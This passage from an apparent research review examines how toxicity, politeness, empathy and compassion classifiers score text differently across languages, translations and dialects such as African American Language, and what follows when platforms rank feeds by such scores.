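Because of this gap, a platform with a cut-off of 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many of the sampled tweets in German as in English translation. Across the cut-offs Nogara and colleagues tried, the median increase was about 430 percent for tweets and 410 percent for users.

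They also report that the gap in score between a German tweet and its English translation correlates at 0.9 with the German score, and conclude that the most toxic tweets are overestimated the most. The correlation supports this less than it seems to, because the gap is the German score minus the English one. Even if the two scores were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.9 if the German scores were twice as spread out.

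### Is it the model, the translation or the culture?

Portuguese comments show the same pattern as German tweets, but Kobellarz and Silva (2022) attribute it to the translation. For *Should We Translate?*, they collected about 129,000 comments on Brazil's 2018 election from two news sites and translated them into English. The translations got lower toxicity scores than the originals, and the scores that had been highest fell the most.

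Kobellarz and Silva tested whether Perspective simply scored Portuguese higher by comparing untranslated collections of very toxic and of neutral comments in each language. The two languages scored about the same, so they concluded that the translation had probably removed toxicity. This check is sensible but not strong. The Portuguese collections were toxic tweets and neutral Brazilian product reviews, while the English ones were toxic Wikipedia comments and neutral Reddit discussions of subjects such as science and history. Texts this extreme are likely to score near the top or bottom of the scale in any language, so they are little evidence of how Perspective scores ordinary political comments. One comment in the election data fell from 0.637 to 0.097 in a translation that Kobellarz and Silva considered adequate.

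They also asked readers, which the German study did not do. Three volunteers read each Portuguese comment in a random sample of 100, saw the scores of both versions without knowing which was which, and picked the score that suited the comment better. The volunteers chose the original's score 57.7 percent of the time. They agreed with each other only a little more than they would have by chance, so this is weak evidence that the Portuguese scores were better.

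Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, translated in the opposite direction, using Google Translate to put 50 hateful English sentences into Portuguese and other languages. They checked the Portuguese versions by hand. Of the 50 sentences, 34 scored higher in Portuguese than in English. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. If the only effect were that translation softens a text, the Portuguese translations should have scored lower.

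Putting the two directions together can separate the model from the translation. Let *m* be how much higher the classifier scores Portuguese than English when the content and tone are the same, and let *t* be how much toxicity a translation removes. The gap is the Portuguese version's score minus the English version's score:

Portuguese original, English translation: gap = m + t

English original, Portuguese translation: gap = m − t

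With invented gaps of 0.10 and 0.02, *m* is their average, 0.06, and *t* is half their difference, 0.04. These formulas work only if translation softens texts equally in both directions and the two sets of texts are similar. They can't be used on the Portuguese studies, because one study used election comments and the other used short hateful sentences.

A single value of *m* may also be too simple. In the ten example pairs that Pozzobon and colleagues print, the sentences about women, gay people or Black people scored higher in Portuguese, while those about Hindus, Arabs, Chinese people or trans people scored higher in English. One translation replaced "queers" with the milder "gays", and the score still rose from 0.47 to 0.80. Subtracting a constant from every Portuguese score would widen the gaps where the English score was already higher.

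Even a perfect estimate of *m* would not show whether a difference in scores reflects culture or a fault in the model. Portuguese readers might really find a sentence harsher than English readers do, in which case a classifier that predicts readers' perceptions should give the Portuguese version a higher score. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need native readers in both countries to rate the version in their own language, without knowing whether it is a translation. The classifier is working correctly if the ratings differ by as much as the scores do, and is at fault if the scores differ but the ratings match. Readers in the two countries may use the rating scale differently, so this design still depends on the kind of rater analysis that Sachdeva and colleagues used for hate speech.

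The part of the change that comes from culture can be large. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked people in six countries how they would feel in 400 situations, such as not tipping a waiter. Native speakers checked the translations, and the questions contained no emotion words, so little tone could be lost in translation. The most common answers in Germany and India matched for only 29 percent of the situations, compared with 55 percent for the best-matched pairs of countries. Some of this disagreement must be noise, because each country's answer usually came from about five people. Belay and colleagues don't report how often two panels from the same country would have matched.

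### What translation does to tone

Politeness research examines more directly how translation affects tone. *Comparing Styles across Languages* (2023), an earlier paper by Shreya Havaldar and other colleagues, introduced a set of conversations between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. According to *The FIX Benchmark* (2024), the set has 22,800 snippets, which native speakers of each language rated from −2 (very rude) to 2 (very polite).

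Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, used these ratings to train a separate politeness scorer for each language, and used other data to do the same for intimacy and formality. They then translated texts, scored each original and each translation with the scorer for its own language, and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores. With perfect scorers and perfect translation, the correlation would be 1. The best system, Google Translate, averaged 0.58.

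Translations were also more neutral, with few very rude or very polite texts. The standard deviation of politeness was 0.20 in texts by Japanese writers but 0.09 in English texts translated into Japanese. The corresponding figures were 0.20 and 0.13 for Chinese, and 0.23 and 0.17 for Spanish. If the spread of compassion scores shrank as much as that of politeness scores did in Japanese, a message 0.40 above average would be only about 0.18 above average after translation. A platform that ranked translated messages alongside native ones would then place the warmest translated messages too low.

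Part of this shrinkage could come from the scorers, which were trained on native text. A model tends to give middling scores when unfamiliar text makes its predictions uncertain. But the translations probably lost some tone too, because bilingual speakers preferred translations that Havaldar and colleagues made with a method designed to preserve it. The method gives the translator five native texts in a similar style as examples. It raised the average correlation for politeness from 0.53 to 0.70, while asking the translator to preserve the style, without examples, raised it to 0.60.

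The usual automatic measures of translation quality agreed well with one another but did not correlate positively with how well a translation kept the original's style. So a developer who translates condolences before scoring them can't take a good translation-quality score as evidence that the translation kept their warmth.

This design handles language differences better than a single multilingual classifier, because each scorer learned from native readers. But it can't show that a score of 0.7 means the same in Japanese as in English. A correlation can reveal scrambled tone, but it doesn't change when every score in one language shifts by the same amount.

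### Why toxicity is only a partial guide to compassion

Most of this evidence concerns toxicity because toxicity is the attribute with multilingual scores. In 2022, Kobellarz and Silva reported that Perspective's toxicity score worked in Portuguese and many other languages, but its experimental attributes worked only in English. The German spikes are also a fault in one toxicity model, and there is no reason to expect the same fault in a compassion classifier.

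Similar failures would hurt different people, though: the targets of toxic comments and the writers of compassionate ones. Toxicity and compassion are both rare in online comments, so a classifier that can't interpret a comment will usually give it a low score for either. In a language the model handles poorly, more insults might therefore get past moderation, while condolences might be ranked below English ones. Translation that flattens tone would have the same two effects.

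Compassion may also be harder to translate than toxicity. Many insults depend on a single word and often remain insulting when translated literally. Condolences depend more on conventional phrases whose meaning is not in the individual words. But some toxicity is equally specific to a culture, such as the slurs that Lee and colleagues found behind many disagreements between countries. The clearest cases of compassion may also be easy to recognize anywhere because of its common core.

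The testing method carries over from the toxicity research, and so does the finding that a widely used score can be several times higher in one language than in another for nearly the same content.

### Scores for empathy in other languages

The closest evidence comes from chatbots that reply to people in distress. Gupta and colleagues translated 100 English posts into 30 languages, and twelve chatbots replied in each language and in English. The researchers then ran English EPITOME classifiers on translations of the replies to check each one for an emotional reaction, an interpretation and an exploration. Two replies counted as consistent only if all three results matched.

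GPT-4o had the best result, with replies that matched its English ones 82 percent of the time. The best openly available model reached 67 percent and the worst 45 percent. GPT-4o did better in languages written in the Latin alphabet (86 percent) than in those with Indic scripts (77 percent).

These figures measure the chatbots' consistency only if the English classifiers work equally well on translated text. If they don't, a chatbot could be equally empathetic in Tamil and English and still score low. Even in English, the classifiers were only 87, 96 and 87 percent accurate. If their errors were independent, two replies with the same true profile would match only about 56 percent of the time. GPT-4o's replies matched 82 percent of the time, so the errors on them can't be that independent, but we can't tell from these results what a perfectly consistent chatbot would score.

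Translating replies into another language and back is an easy way to find out how much of the mismatch comes from translation. Gupta and colleagues did this with factual answers in English, using ten languages, and compared the results with the originals. Agreement was 0.89 for Persian and 0.86 for Japanese. Running the empathy classifiers on replies before and after the same process would require no clinical experts. The test would not catch every translation problem, because a translation system may handle Persian it produced more easily than Persian written by a Persian speaker.

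Two other choices limit what the study can show about condolences. Gupta and colleagues merged EPITOME's "weak" and "strong" grades, so "I am so sorry for your loss" and "I hope this is your last sorrow" would both count as containing an emotional reaction, even if the original grades would have differed. They also used the English reply as the standard, so a chatbot could lose points for adapting its sympathy to Japanese or Persian custom.

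*SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) used language models to judge chatbot replies in their original language, so the replies didn't need to be translated. Three chatbots answered 500 messages about stress, panic, loneliness, displacement and tension in both English and Ukrainian, and three other models scored every reply from 1 to 5. A native Ukrainian speaker with advanced English also scored 300 of the 3,000 replies. The table shows how the average scores changed from English to Ukrainian.

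| Chatbot | Empathy, human | Empathy, model judges | Cultural grounding, human | Cultural grounding, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.14 → 3.56 | 3.58 → 3.57 | 3.54 → 3.74 | 2.77 → 3.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.44 → 2.72 | 3.49 → 3.39 | 3.70 → 2.50 | 2.60 → 3.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.70 → 2.58 | 3.62 → 3.38 | 3.26 → 2.16 | 2.74 → 3.31 |

The human rater found Llama's replies much less empathetic in Ukrainian, scoring them 1.12 points lower, while the model judges scored them only 0.24 points lower. The model judges gave all three chatbots higher scores in Ukrainian for cultural grounding, meaning whether a reply takes account of the user's language and background, but the human rater gave two of them much lower scores. The model judges may have treated the use of Ukrainian itself as a sign of cultural grounding, though Chorna did not test this.

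Across individual replies, the judges' empathy scores had a correlation of 0.198 with the human's scores, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. For cultural grounding, the correlation was −0.095, which is not significantly different from zero. Newer models have since overtaken all the judge models, so current judges may do better.

The human scores are also uncertain because they came from one person. Another Ukrainian might have disagreed with many of them. A native speaker may also notice clumsy phrasing more readily in Ukrainian than in English, which would make the annotator stricter in Ukrainian.

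The correlations are hard to interpret because they pool both languages. If the human gave Ukrainian replies lower scores than English ones and the judges gave them higher scores, the pooled correlation would be low even if the human and the judges ranked the replies within each language in the same order. In that case, a developer could use the judges to choose between two Ukrainian replies, but not to compare Ukrainian replies with English ones. Separate correlations for the two languages would show whether this happened, and Chorna's public data should make them easy to calculate.

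## How scores change between dialects and communities of one language

Comparing two dialects of English changes far fewer things than comparing English replies with Ukrainian ones, which differ in language and country and often involve translation. Researchers have most often tested African American Language (AAL), the variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, which many papers call African American English. It has its own grammar, in which "I be out every Friday" describes a habit. An AAL message and its Standard American English equivalent can come from the same country and website, and the classifier can score both without translation software.

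Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, measured how well meaning survives a change of dialect. Yang used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. AAL tweets and human rewrites of them in standard English had a similarity of 0.92. The standard versions and their translations into six languages had similarities from 0.53 to 0.87, and unrelated texts averaged 0.41. Dialect rewrites therefore preserve content better than translations do. They may not preserve warmth, because a rewrite can keep what a message states but lose how friendly it sounds.

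Most studies compare tweets written by different people rather than matched pairs, which leaves several confounds. One is topic. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) identified two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets, and one was strongly associated with AAL. Another is audience, since people write differently to friends than to strangers. Members of some groups also use slurs for their own group as terms of affection, though the same word from an outsider is an insult. Researchers also usually infer a tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, so a single word can both mark a tweet as AAL and lead a classifier to label it toxic.

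### How one word can raise a score

In the toxicity research, the problem first appeared with identity terms. Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments, so the model learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as the held-back test data, about 9.6 percent, more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic.

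To measure the effect, they put identity terms into sentence templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", which produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the worst-affected terms and retrained the model. The sum of the differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate fell by 29 percent. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The remedy was easy to apply, but it removed only part of the bias and works only for terms someone has thought to list.

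### Tweets in African American Language

Dialect bias is harder to fix with a word list. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two large collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive content. The more strongly a tweet's words suggested African American Language (AAL), the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

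Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not called offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46 percent of those in AAL and 9 percent of those in white-aligned English, meaning English with vocabulary typical of white neighbourhoods. This gap was not visible in overall accuracy, which was higher for AAL (94 percent) than for white-aligned English (88 percent). The classifier could wrongly flag 46 percent of the inoffensive AAL tweets and still be 94 percent accurate only if at least 87 percent of the AAL tweets in the test data were labelled offensive. A classifier that flagged nearly everything in AAL would therefore look accurate. Sap and colleagues also scored phrases with Perspective, which rated "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent for toxicity and the AAL equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95 percent.

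Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five datasets and applied them to tweets by people whose language was mostly black-aligned or mostly white-aligned. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets containing a reclaimed form of a racial slur. The table shows the percentage of tweets that received each label, with each classifier identified by the size of its training dataset.

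| Label (size of training dataset) | All tweets, black-aligned | All tweets, white-aligned | With the slur, black-aligned | With the slur, white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism (16,849) | 8.3 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Hate speech (24,783) | 4.9 | 1.9 | 57.8 | 64.5 |
| Offensive (24,783) | 17.3 | 6.5 | 41.8 | 34.7 |
| Harassment (20,360) | 3.2 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Hate speech (91,951) | 11.1 | 6.1 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
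| Abusive (91,951) | 17.8 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 6.7 |

The left half of the table compares averages, so it can't separate bias from a real difference in how abusive the two sets of tweets are. The right half is a rough attempt at matching. Most of the gaps shrink, and for hate speech they reverse, which suggests that much of the original difference came from a few words. But Davidson and colleagues expected white users of this slur to be the more hostile group, so near-equal rates could still mean that the classifiers penalised Black users unfairly. They also had no trustworthy labels for which tweets were abusive, so neither half of the table can show how large the bias is.

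### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment to find out how much of the problem comes from annotators. Separate groups of crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each condition. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The researchers encouraged a third group to consider the author's likely race directly. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for the AAL tweets.

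| Question | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

All differences from the first column were statistically significant except the one for dialect on the second question. Since the tweets were the same, the labels depended partly on who the annotators imagined had written them. Annotators judging whether a message is compassionate also have to imagine its writer.

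The lower figures aren't necessarily correct. Three quarters of the crowdworkers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that context changes the labels, but it doesn't show which labels are correct, because it had no panel of AAL speakers whose labels could serve as a standard.

### What newer systems still get wrong

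*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of five commercial moderation services, to which researchers sent more than five million queries in 2024. They reused the sentence templates from the Wikipedia study and replaced terms for majority groups with terms for minorities. Most minority terms still raised the score. The term "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

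Perspective had improved in one respect. Neutral sentences that merely mentioned a group made up 6 percent of its false alarms that the researchers examined, compared with 27 percent for Microsoft's service. On a set of mostly implicit statements, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless ones but missed 75 percent of the hateful ones, so the low rate is partly due to a cut-off that few statements of either kind reached. The false alarms that the researchers examined included some on dialect for all five services and some on reclaimed slurs for three, but the audit doesn't include a false-alarm rate for AAL to compare with the 46 percent from 2019.

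Earlier systems had particular trouble with reclaimed slurs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, discuss a 2021 test in which four models correctly classified only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless sentences containing a reclaimed slur, but almost all harmless sentences containing swearing. They attribute this to training data that contains plenty of friendly swearing and very little friendly use of slurs. In one of the harmless sentences, the writer declares love for friends, calls them by the slur, and adds that they are the "Closest thing to family I got for real." A compassion classifier should give that sentence a fairly high score.

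Dialect also affects general language models, which developers increasingly use as judges. Yang gave current models, including GPT-5.5, about 300 reasoning problems in each dialect, and every model family did worse on the AAL versions. Splitting the text into single characters, so that unusual spellings no longer broke into odd fragments, didn't consistently narrow the accuracy gap. Yang also found unstable dialect preferences in reward models. In nine smaller models, a simple classifier could identify the dialect of a problem from the model's internal activations about 99 percent of the time. A compassion classifier built on such a model could therefore detect dialect, and would learn to use it if the training labels correlated with it. But solving reasoning problems is a different task from judging warmth, so we can infer little about compassion scores from the size of the accuracy gap.

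The closest evidence on feelings comes from *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), which collected labels for seven emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, posted from 2010 to 2014. For tweets with many AAL features, only Black annotators fluent in AAL set the reference labels, a standard the priming experiment lacked. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60 percent of these tweets and 25 percent of the others. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often, but its rate was still 2.8 times as high for AAL. It also missed joy four times as often in AAL. Since it missed only about 9 percent of joyful tweets on average, the gap was probably around ten percentage points.

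The labelling procedure makes some of these results firmer than others. The Black annotators generally saw more emotion in every kind of tweet, and they alone labelled the AAL tweets. Those tweets therefore gave models more emotions to miss and fewer chances to detect one falsely. The false anger appeared despite this, so the labelling is unlikely to explain it. Models missed sadness 1.3 to 3.1 times as often in AAL, depending on the model, but the labelling could account for part of that difference. The joy results are less affected because the two groups of annotators didn't differ significantly on joy. Only three Black annotators took part, and a quarter of the AAL tweets had a label from only one of them.

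### When a score stops tracking the quality

These classifiers could all still tell some insults from friendly messages in AAL, but a measure can also completely stop tracking what it is meant to measure in one group. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues recruited 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half white, matched on age and gender. The participants filled in a standard depression questionnaire and shared their posts. Earlier research had found that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often. Among the white participants, use of these words rose with depression. Among the Black participants, use of them was higher on average but didn't change with depression.

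Rai and colleagues also trained models to predict depression from the posts, using equal amounts of text from each group. The table shows the correlation between predicted and reported depression for the more successful set of models.

| Training data | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

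In the factor model, the higher average use of "I" among Black participants is a difference in the intercept, which an analyst who knew its size could subtract. The flat line is a difference in the loading, which was close to zero, and no adjustment can correct for that. To estimate the construct from a score, the analyst subtracts the intercept and divides by the loading, which also divides the noise by the loading. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the construct runs from 0 to 1. The estimate is then typically off by about 0.13 with a loading of 0.8, by 0.2 with a loading of 0.5, and by 1, the width of the whole scale, with a loading of 0.1. With a loading of zero, the calculation is impossible because every level of depression produces the same expected score.

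New labels from the group being studied don't necessarily help either. German readers' judgements could teach a classifier to rank sympathy cards as Germans do, because the cards contain the information that Germans respond to. But the model trained on Black participants' posts still reached only 0.13 on other Black participants, so the posts may not contain the information required for the prediction.

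Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in markers they didn't examine. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the setting may explain the result, because Facebook posts are public and people who face prejudice may keep such disclosures for private conversations. De Freitas also objected that one of the study's language models, BERT, was trained only on books and Wikipedia. Models using word counts and topics did just as badly, so BERT's training can't be the whole explanation, but a newer model might detect signals that both approaches missed. The result is still a reason not to assume that a marker found in one group works in another, even when both speak English in the same country.

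A loading near zero is probably less likely for compassion scores of the kind Jigsaw produced. A person may never write about their depression, but perceived compassion is a reader's judgment of a text. If readers in a community agree that a message is caring, they must be responding to something in the message or its context. The risk is greater for scores meant to measure how compassionate the *writer* is.

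### Communities with their own ideas of good behaviour

People who share a dialect may still belong to communities with different manners. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which many prominent American drag queens' Twitter accounts got higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. The researchers who ran the study argued that drag queens' mock insults are a prosocial practice that helps them cope with hostility. A compassion classifier that relies only on wording would presumably give these exchanges a low score, although the people in them may find them supportive.

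Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, studied what communities on Reddit reward. They took 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 forums, half from 2016 and half from 2022, and asked GPT-4o for up to three keywords explaining why each comment might have earned its votes. Merging similar keywords left 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. They then tested whether existing models of prosocial behaviour, which measure qualities such as politeness and supportiveness, detected the comments showing each value. The models detected at least a quarter of the relevant comments for only 14 of the 64 values and 10 of the 72, so on average they failed to capture 82 percent of the values.

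This figure is easy to misread. Humour was the most widespread value, with 6,785 comments, and "concise" was also common in 2016. A compassion classifier should give most jokes a low score, so missing them is not a fault. People may also upvote a comment because they agree with it or because it was well timed. GPT-4o supplied the list of values, and two people who checked a sample judged that 77 percent of the values it named were present.

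The study does support a narrower objection to calling a platform's ranking "prosocial" or "good" when it is based on politeness and supportiveness, because such a ranking leaves out most of what the platform's own communities like. To show that classifiers miss *compassion* in certain forums, researchers would have to ask members which comments they found caring, which in a cancer support group might include a joke.

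### Missed compassion or falsely credited compassion?

None of these studies measured a compassion classifier's errors on AAL, so any prediction has to be inferred from related scores. For AAL and for communities that use reclaimed slurs or mock insults, a classifier is more likely to miss compassion than to find it where there is none. Classifiers tend to score this vocabulary as hostile, and annotators who tag a news comment as hostile will rarely tag it as compassionate too. Dorn and colleagues found that the labels of models and of annotators who don't speak AAL depended more on profanity than AAL speakers' labels did. The compassion score of a caring AAL message may therefore fall only a little if the message has no swearing or slurs, but the score of the one about friends who are like family could fall a lot.

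The penalty for compassion could be smaller than their results for anger suggest. Compassion draws partly on their category "love", which included caring and gratitude and was the only emotion on which the models agreed more with the Black annotators than with the others. But compassion also draws on sympathy, which fell under "sadness", and the models missed sadness more often in AAL.

Classifiers are more likely to credit compassion falsely in polite standard English. In the audit of moderation services, words such as "brave", "health" and "respect" helped hateful statements pass as harmless. GPT-4o-mini also falsely detected joy 1.6 times as often in tweets with few AAL features. By the same logic, a condescending message such as "I'm so sorry you were never taught to think" could get a high compassion score because of its first three words. If both inferences are right, a classifier comparing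 the two dialects would score some warm AAL messages below some cold ones in standard English.

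## What happens when feeds are ranked by virtue scores

A classifier's errors affect writers only when someone uses its scores. If a platform sorts comments by these scores, a score that is slightly too low can move a caring message from the top of the page to where few readers will see it. Two experiments have tested such rankings, both with Jigsaw's classifiers and only with participants living in the United States.

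### News comments under two articles

Saltz and colleagues showed 460 English-speaking news readers mock-ups of the comment sections under two *New York Times* articles, a political opinion piece and a list of New York's 100 best restaurants. Everyone saw ten comments under each article. A control group saw comments in the newspaper's order, while the other groups saw the ten that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. The table shows how informative readers found each section, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very).

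| Ranking | Politics article | Restaurant article |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's order | 2.13 | 2.98 |
| Constructiveness | 2.69 | 3.33 |
| Curiosity | 2.65 | 2.80 |
| Personal stories | 2.12 | 3.28 |

Under the politics article, ranking by constructiveness or curiosity made the comments seem clearly more informative and raised their perceived trustworthiness from 1.89 to about 2.3. Readers also thought a newcomer would be less likely to get hostile replies. Under the restaurant article, ranking by curiosity did not help. It scored well below the other two rankings, though not significantly below the control group. Readers wanted recommendations, and one complained that nobody was "really giving any information". Personal stories helped readers choose a restaurant but came across as emotional or biased in a political argument.

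The curiosity classifier may have worked equally well under both articles, but readers wanted different things from the comments. Even a perfectly invariant score can therefore be more useful in one setting than in another. If the value of curiosity changes between two sections of one newspaper, a platform can't assume it will stay the same in another country.

The experiment used only one set of ten comments for each combination of ranking and article, so one or two striking comments could have shifted the ratings. It also didn't test compassion.

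### Six months of re-ranked feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger experiment that did include compassion. Its 9,386 adult participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange posts on Facebook, Reddit and X before they appeared on a desktop computer. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around a presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 2,729 people to keep the platforms' own ranking and divided the rest among five new algorithms.

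Two of the algorithms used Jigsaw's scores. The simpler one, "Uprank Bridging", sorted posts and comments by the average of six attributes:

bridging = (reasoning + personal story + affinity + compassion + respect + curiosity) / 6

Affinity means that a comment refers to interests or outlooks its writer shares with someone else. The other algorithm also pushed down hostile and outraged posts:

score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

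"Persuasion" here covers manipulative rhetoric such as fearmongering. Written out in full, the weights are:

| Attributes | Weight of each |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect, curiosity | +1/6 |
| Fearmongering, stereotyping | −1/6 |
| Scapegoating, moral outrage, alienation | −1/18 |
| Toxicity, identity attack, insult, threat | −1/8 |

Both algorithms moved posts by about 30 percent of the length of the list on average, or 15 places in a list of 50.

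The weights determine how much a bias in one classifier changes a message's total score. If only the compassion score is 0.10 too low for Persian messages, their totals fall by less than 0.02, but they fall by 0.10 if all six bridging scores are too low by the same amount.

The second formula also has the problems of toxicity scores. In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and its AAL equivalent a score of 0.95. With those scores, the toxicity term alone would put the AAL sentence 0.11 behind, and that sentence would need a compassion score 0.67 higher to catch up. Newer versions of the classifier may treat the pair more equally.

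Stray and colleagues left out several classifiers that didn't work as intended. The one for nuance mostly responded to the length of a comment, although they report an AUC of 0.88 on its test data, and the one for profanity flagged too many constructive comments. The compassion classifier's AUC had reached 0.91 by then, but the nuance classifier shows that a high AUC is little evidence of what a score measures, even in English.

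The main outcome was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The table shows the effects of the two algorithms in standard deviations, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Bridging only | Bridging, minus persuasion and toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) |
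| Intergroup empathy | −0.004 (−0.088 to 0.080) | 0.032 (−0.048 to 0.112) |

Raising bridging posts had no significant effect on polarization by itself, but raising them while lowering toxic and outraged posts reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations. The two algorithms' effects were not statistically distinguishable from each other, so the data don't establish that lowering hostile posts caused the whole reduction or that promoting compassion contributed nothing. The significant result has a p-value of about 0.013, but a strict correction for testing five algorithms would raise it to about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study's planned main measure was the average effect across all five algorithms, which was a significant reduction of 0.027 standard deviations.

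Intergroup empathy is the outcome closest to compassion, and neither algorithm changed it detectably. Participants reported whether they found it hard to see things from the other party's point of view and whether they thought it important to try. People who saw more compassionate posts showed no sign of feeling more empathy for their opponents, though the intervals are wide enough to include a small improvement.

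The algorithms could still be practical for a business. The second reduced daily time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.22 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.48 minutes, from an average of about three minutes. The Prosocial Design Network, which reviews evidence on changes to online platforms, rates the support for this approach as "Emergent" in *Upranking Civility*.

### What American results can support

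The two experiments are reasonable evidence that Jigsaw's scores are useful in the United States, since they show that ranking by them can improve how Americans see a comment section and, slightly, how they feel about the other party. They don't show that each score measures the quality it is named after. A ranking could reduce polarization even if its compassion score mainly detected politeness, because polite posts might have the same effect.

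The results provide even less support for using the scores in other countries. Affective polarization between Democrats and Republicans has no exact equivalent in a country with one party or several. The research team built American assumptions into other parts of the experiment too. One of the five algorithms filtered out posts that a language model judged to be of no national interest to a US audience, a sensible filter for this experiment but not for one in Iran. A brief search found no comparable trial outside the United States.

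A successful trial in Germany would show that the ranking benefits German readers, but it could still treat German writers unfairly. Both American experiments measured outcomes for readers. Across the five algorithms, Stray and colleagues found the same reduction in polarization among white participants and everyone else. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether posts by Black and white writers had an equal chance of reaching the top, because readers can't notice caring posts that were ranked too low for them to see.

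### How selection magnifies a fixed bias

A bias that looks modest on average can have a large effect at the top of a ranking. Suppose that groups A and B write equal numbers of posts and are equally compassionate. Each group's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the classifier scores every post from B 0.5 too low (a difference in the intercept). If real scores on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap would be 0.10. The table shows the share of each group's posts that a platform would select.

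| Posts selected | Group A | Group B | A's rate divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 59.9% | 40.1% | 1.5 |
| Top 10% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 2.4 |
| Top 1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 3.9 |

The bias is the same in every row, but the ratio grows because high scores become rare very quickly in a normal distribution, and in B's distribution this happens half a point sooner. At any score *s*, group A has e^(0.5*s* + 0.125) posts for each post from B, which is about 1.9 at a score of 1, 3.1 at a score of 2 and 5.1 at a score of 3.

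Feeds are highly selective because people read only a small part of what is available. If a platform picks one post in a hundred, a post from B has to be in the top 0.4 percent of its group to appear, while a post from A only has to be in the top 1.6 percent. If B is a minority that writes 20 percent of the posts, it gets only about 9 percent of the places in the top tenth.

Unequal loadings can do more harm and be harder to notice. Suppose both groups have the same average score, but B's scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The spread of politeness scores shrank by roughly this much when Havaldar and colleagues translated text into Chinese and Spanish. An auditor who compared averages would find no gap, and the two groups would be equally represented in the top half. In the top 10 percent, however, the platform would select A's posts 2.3 times as often as B's, and in the top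 1 percent about 13 times as often.

These ratios are illustrations, because real scores stop at 0 and 1 and so don't exactly follow a normal distribution. The pattern still holds for most bell-shaped distributions. An audit needs to examine the posts that reach the top, because the difference there can be large even when the average difference is small.

### Writers who adapt to the ranking

The calculation so far treats the posts as fixed, but people who want an audience learn which posts spread. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that ranking gradually changes what people write, and so what everyone can read. The commentary is about ranking by engagement (clicks, likes, replies and shares), but the same argument applies to a feed that ranks posts by compassion scores.

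In the earlier model of condolences, an American's message scored 0.64 and an equally caring German's scored 0.48. If the German raises the share of uplifting content from 0.35 to 0.55, the message will also score 0.64. The writer is no more caring than before, and German readers, who tend to prefer condolences that acknowledge grief, may find the new version less compassionate.

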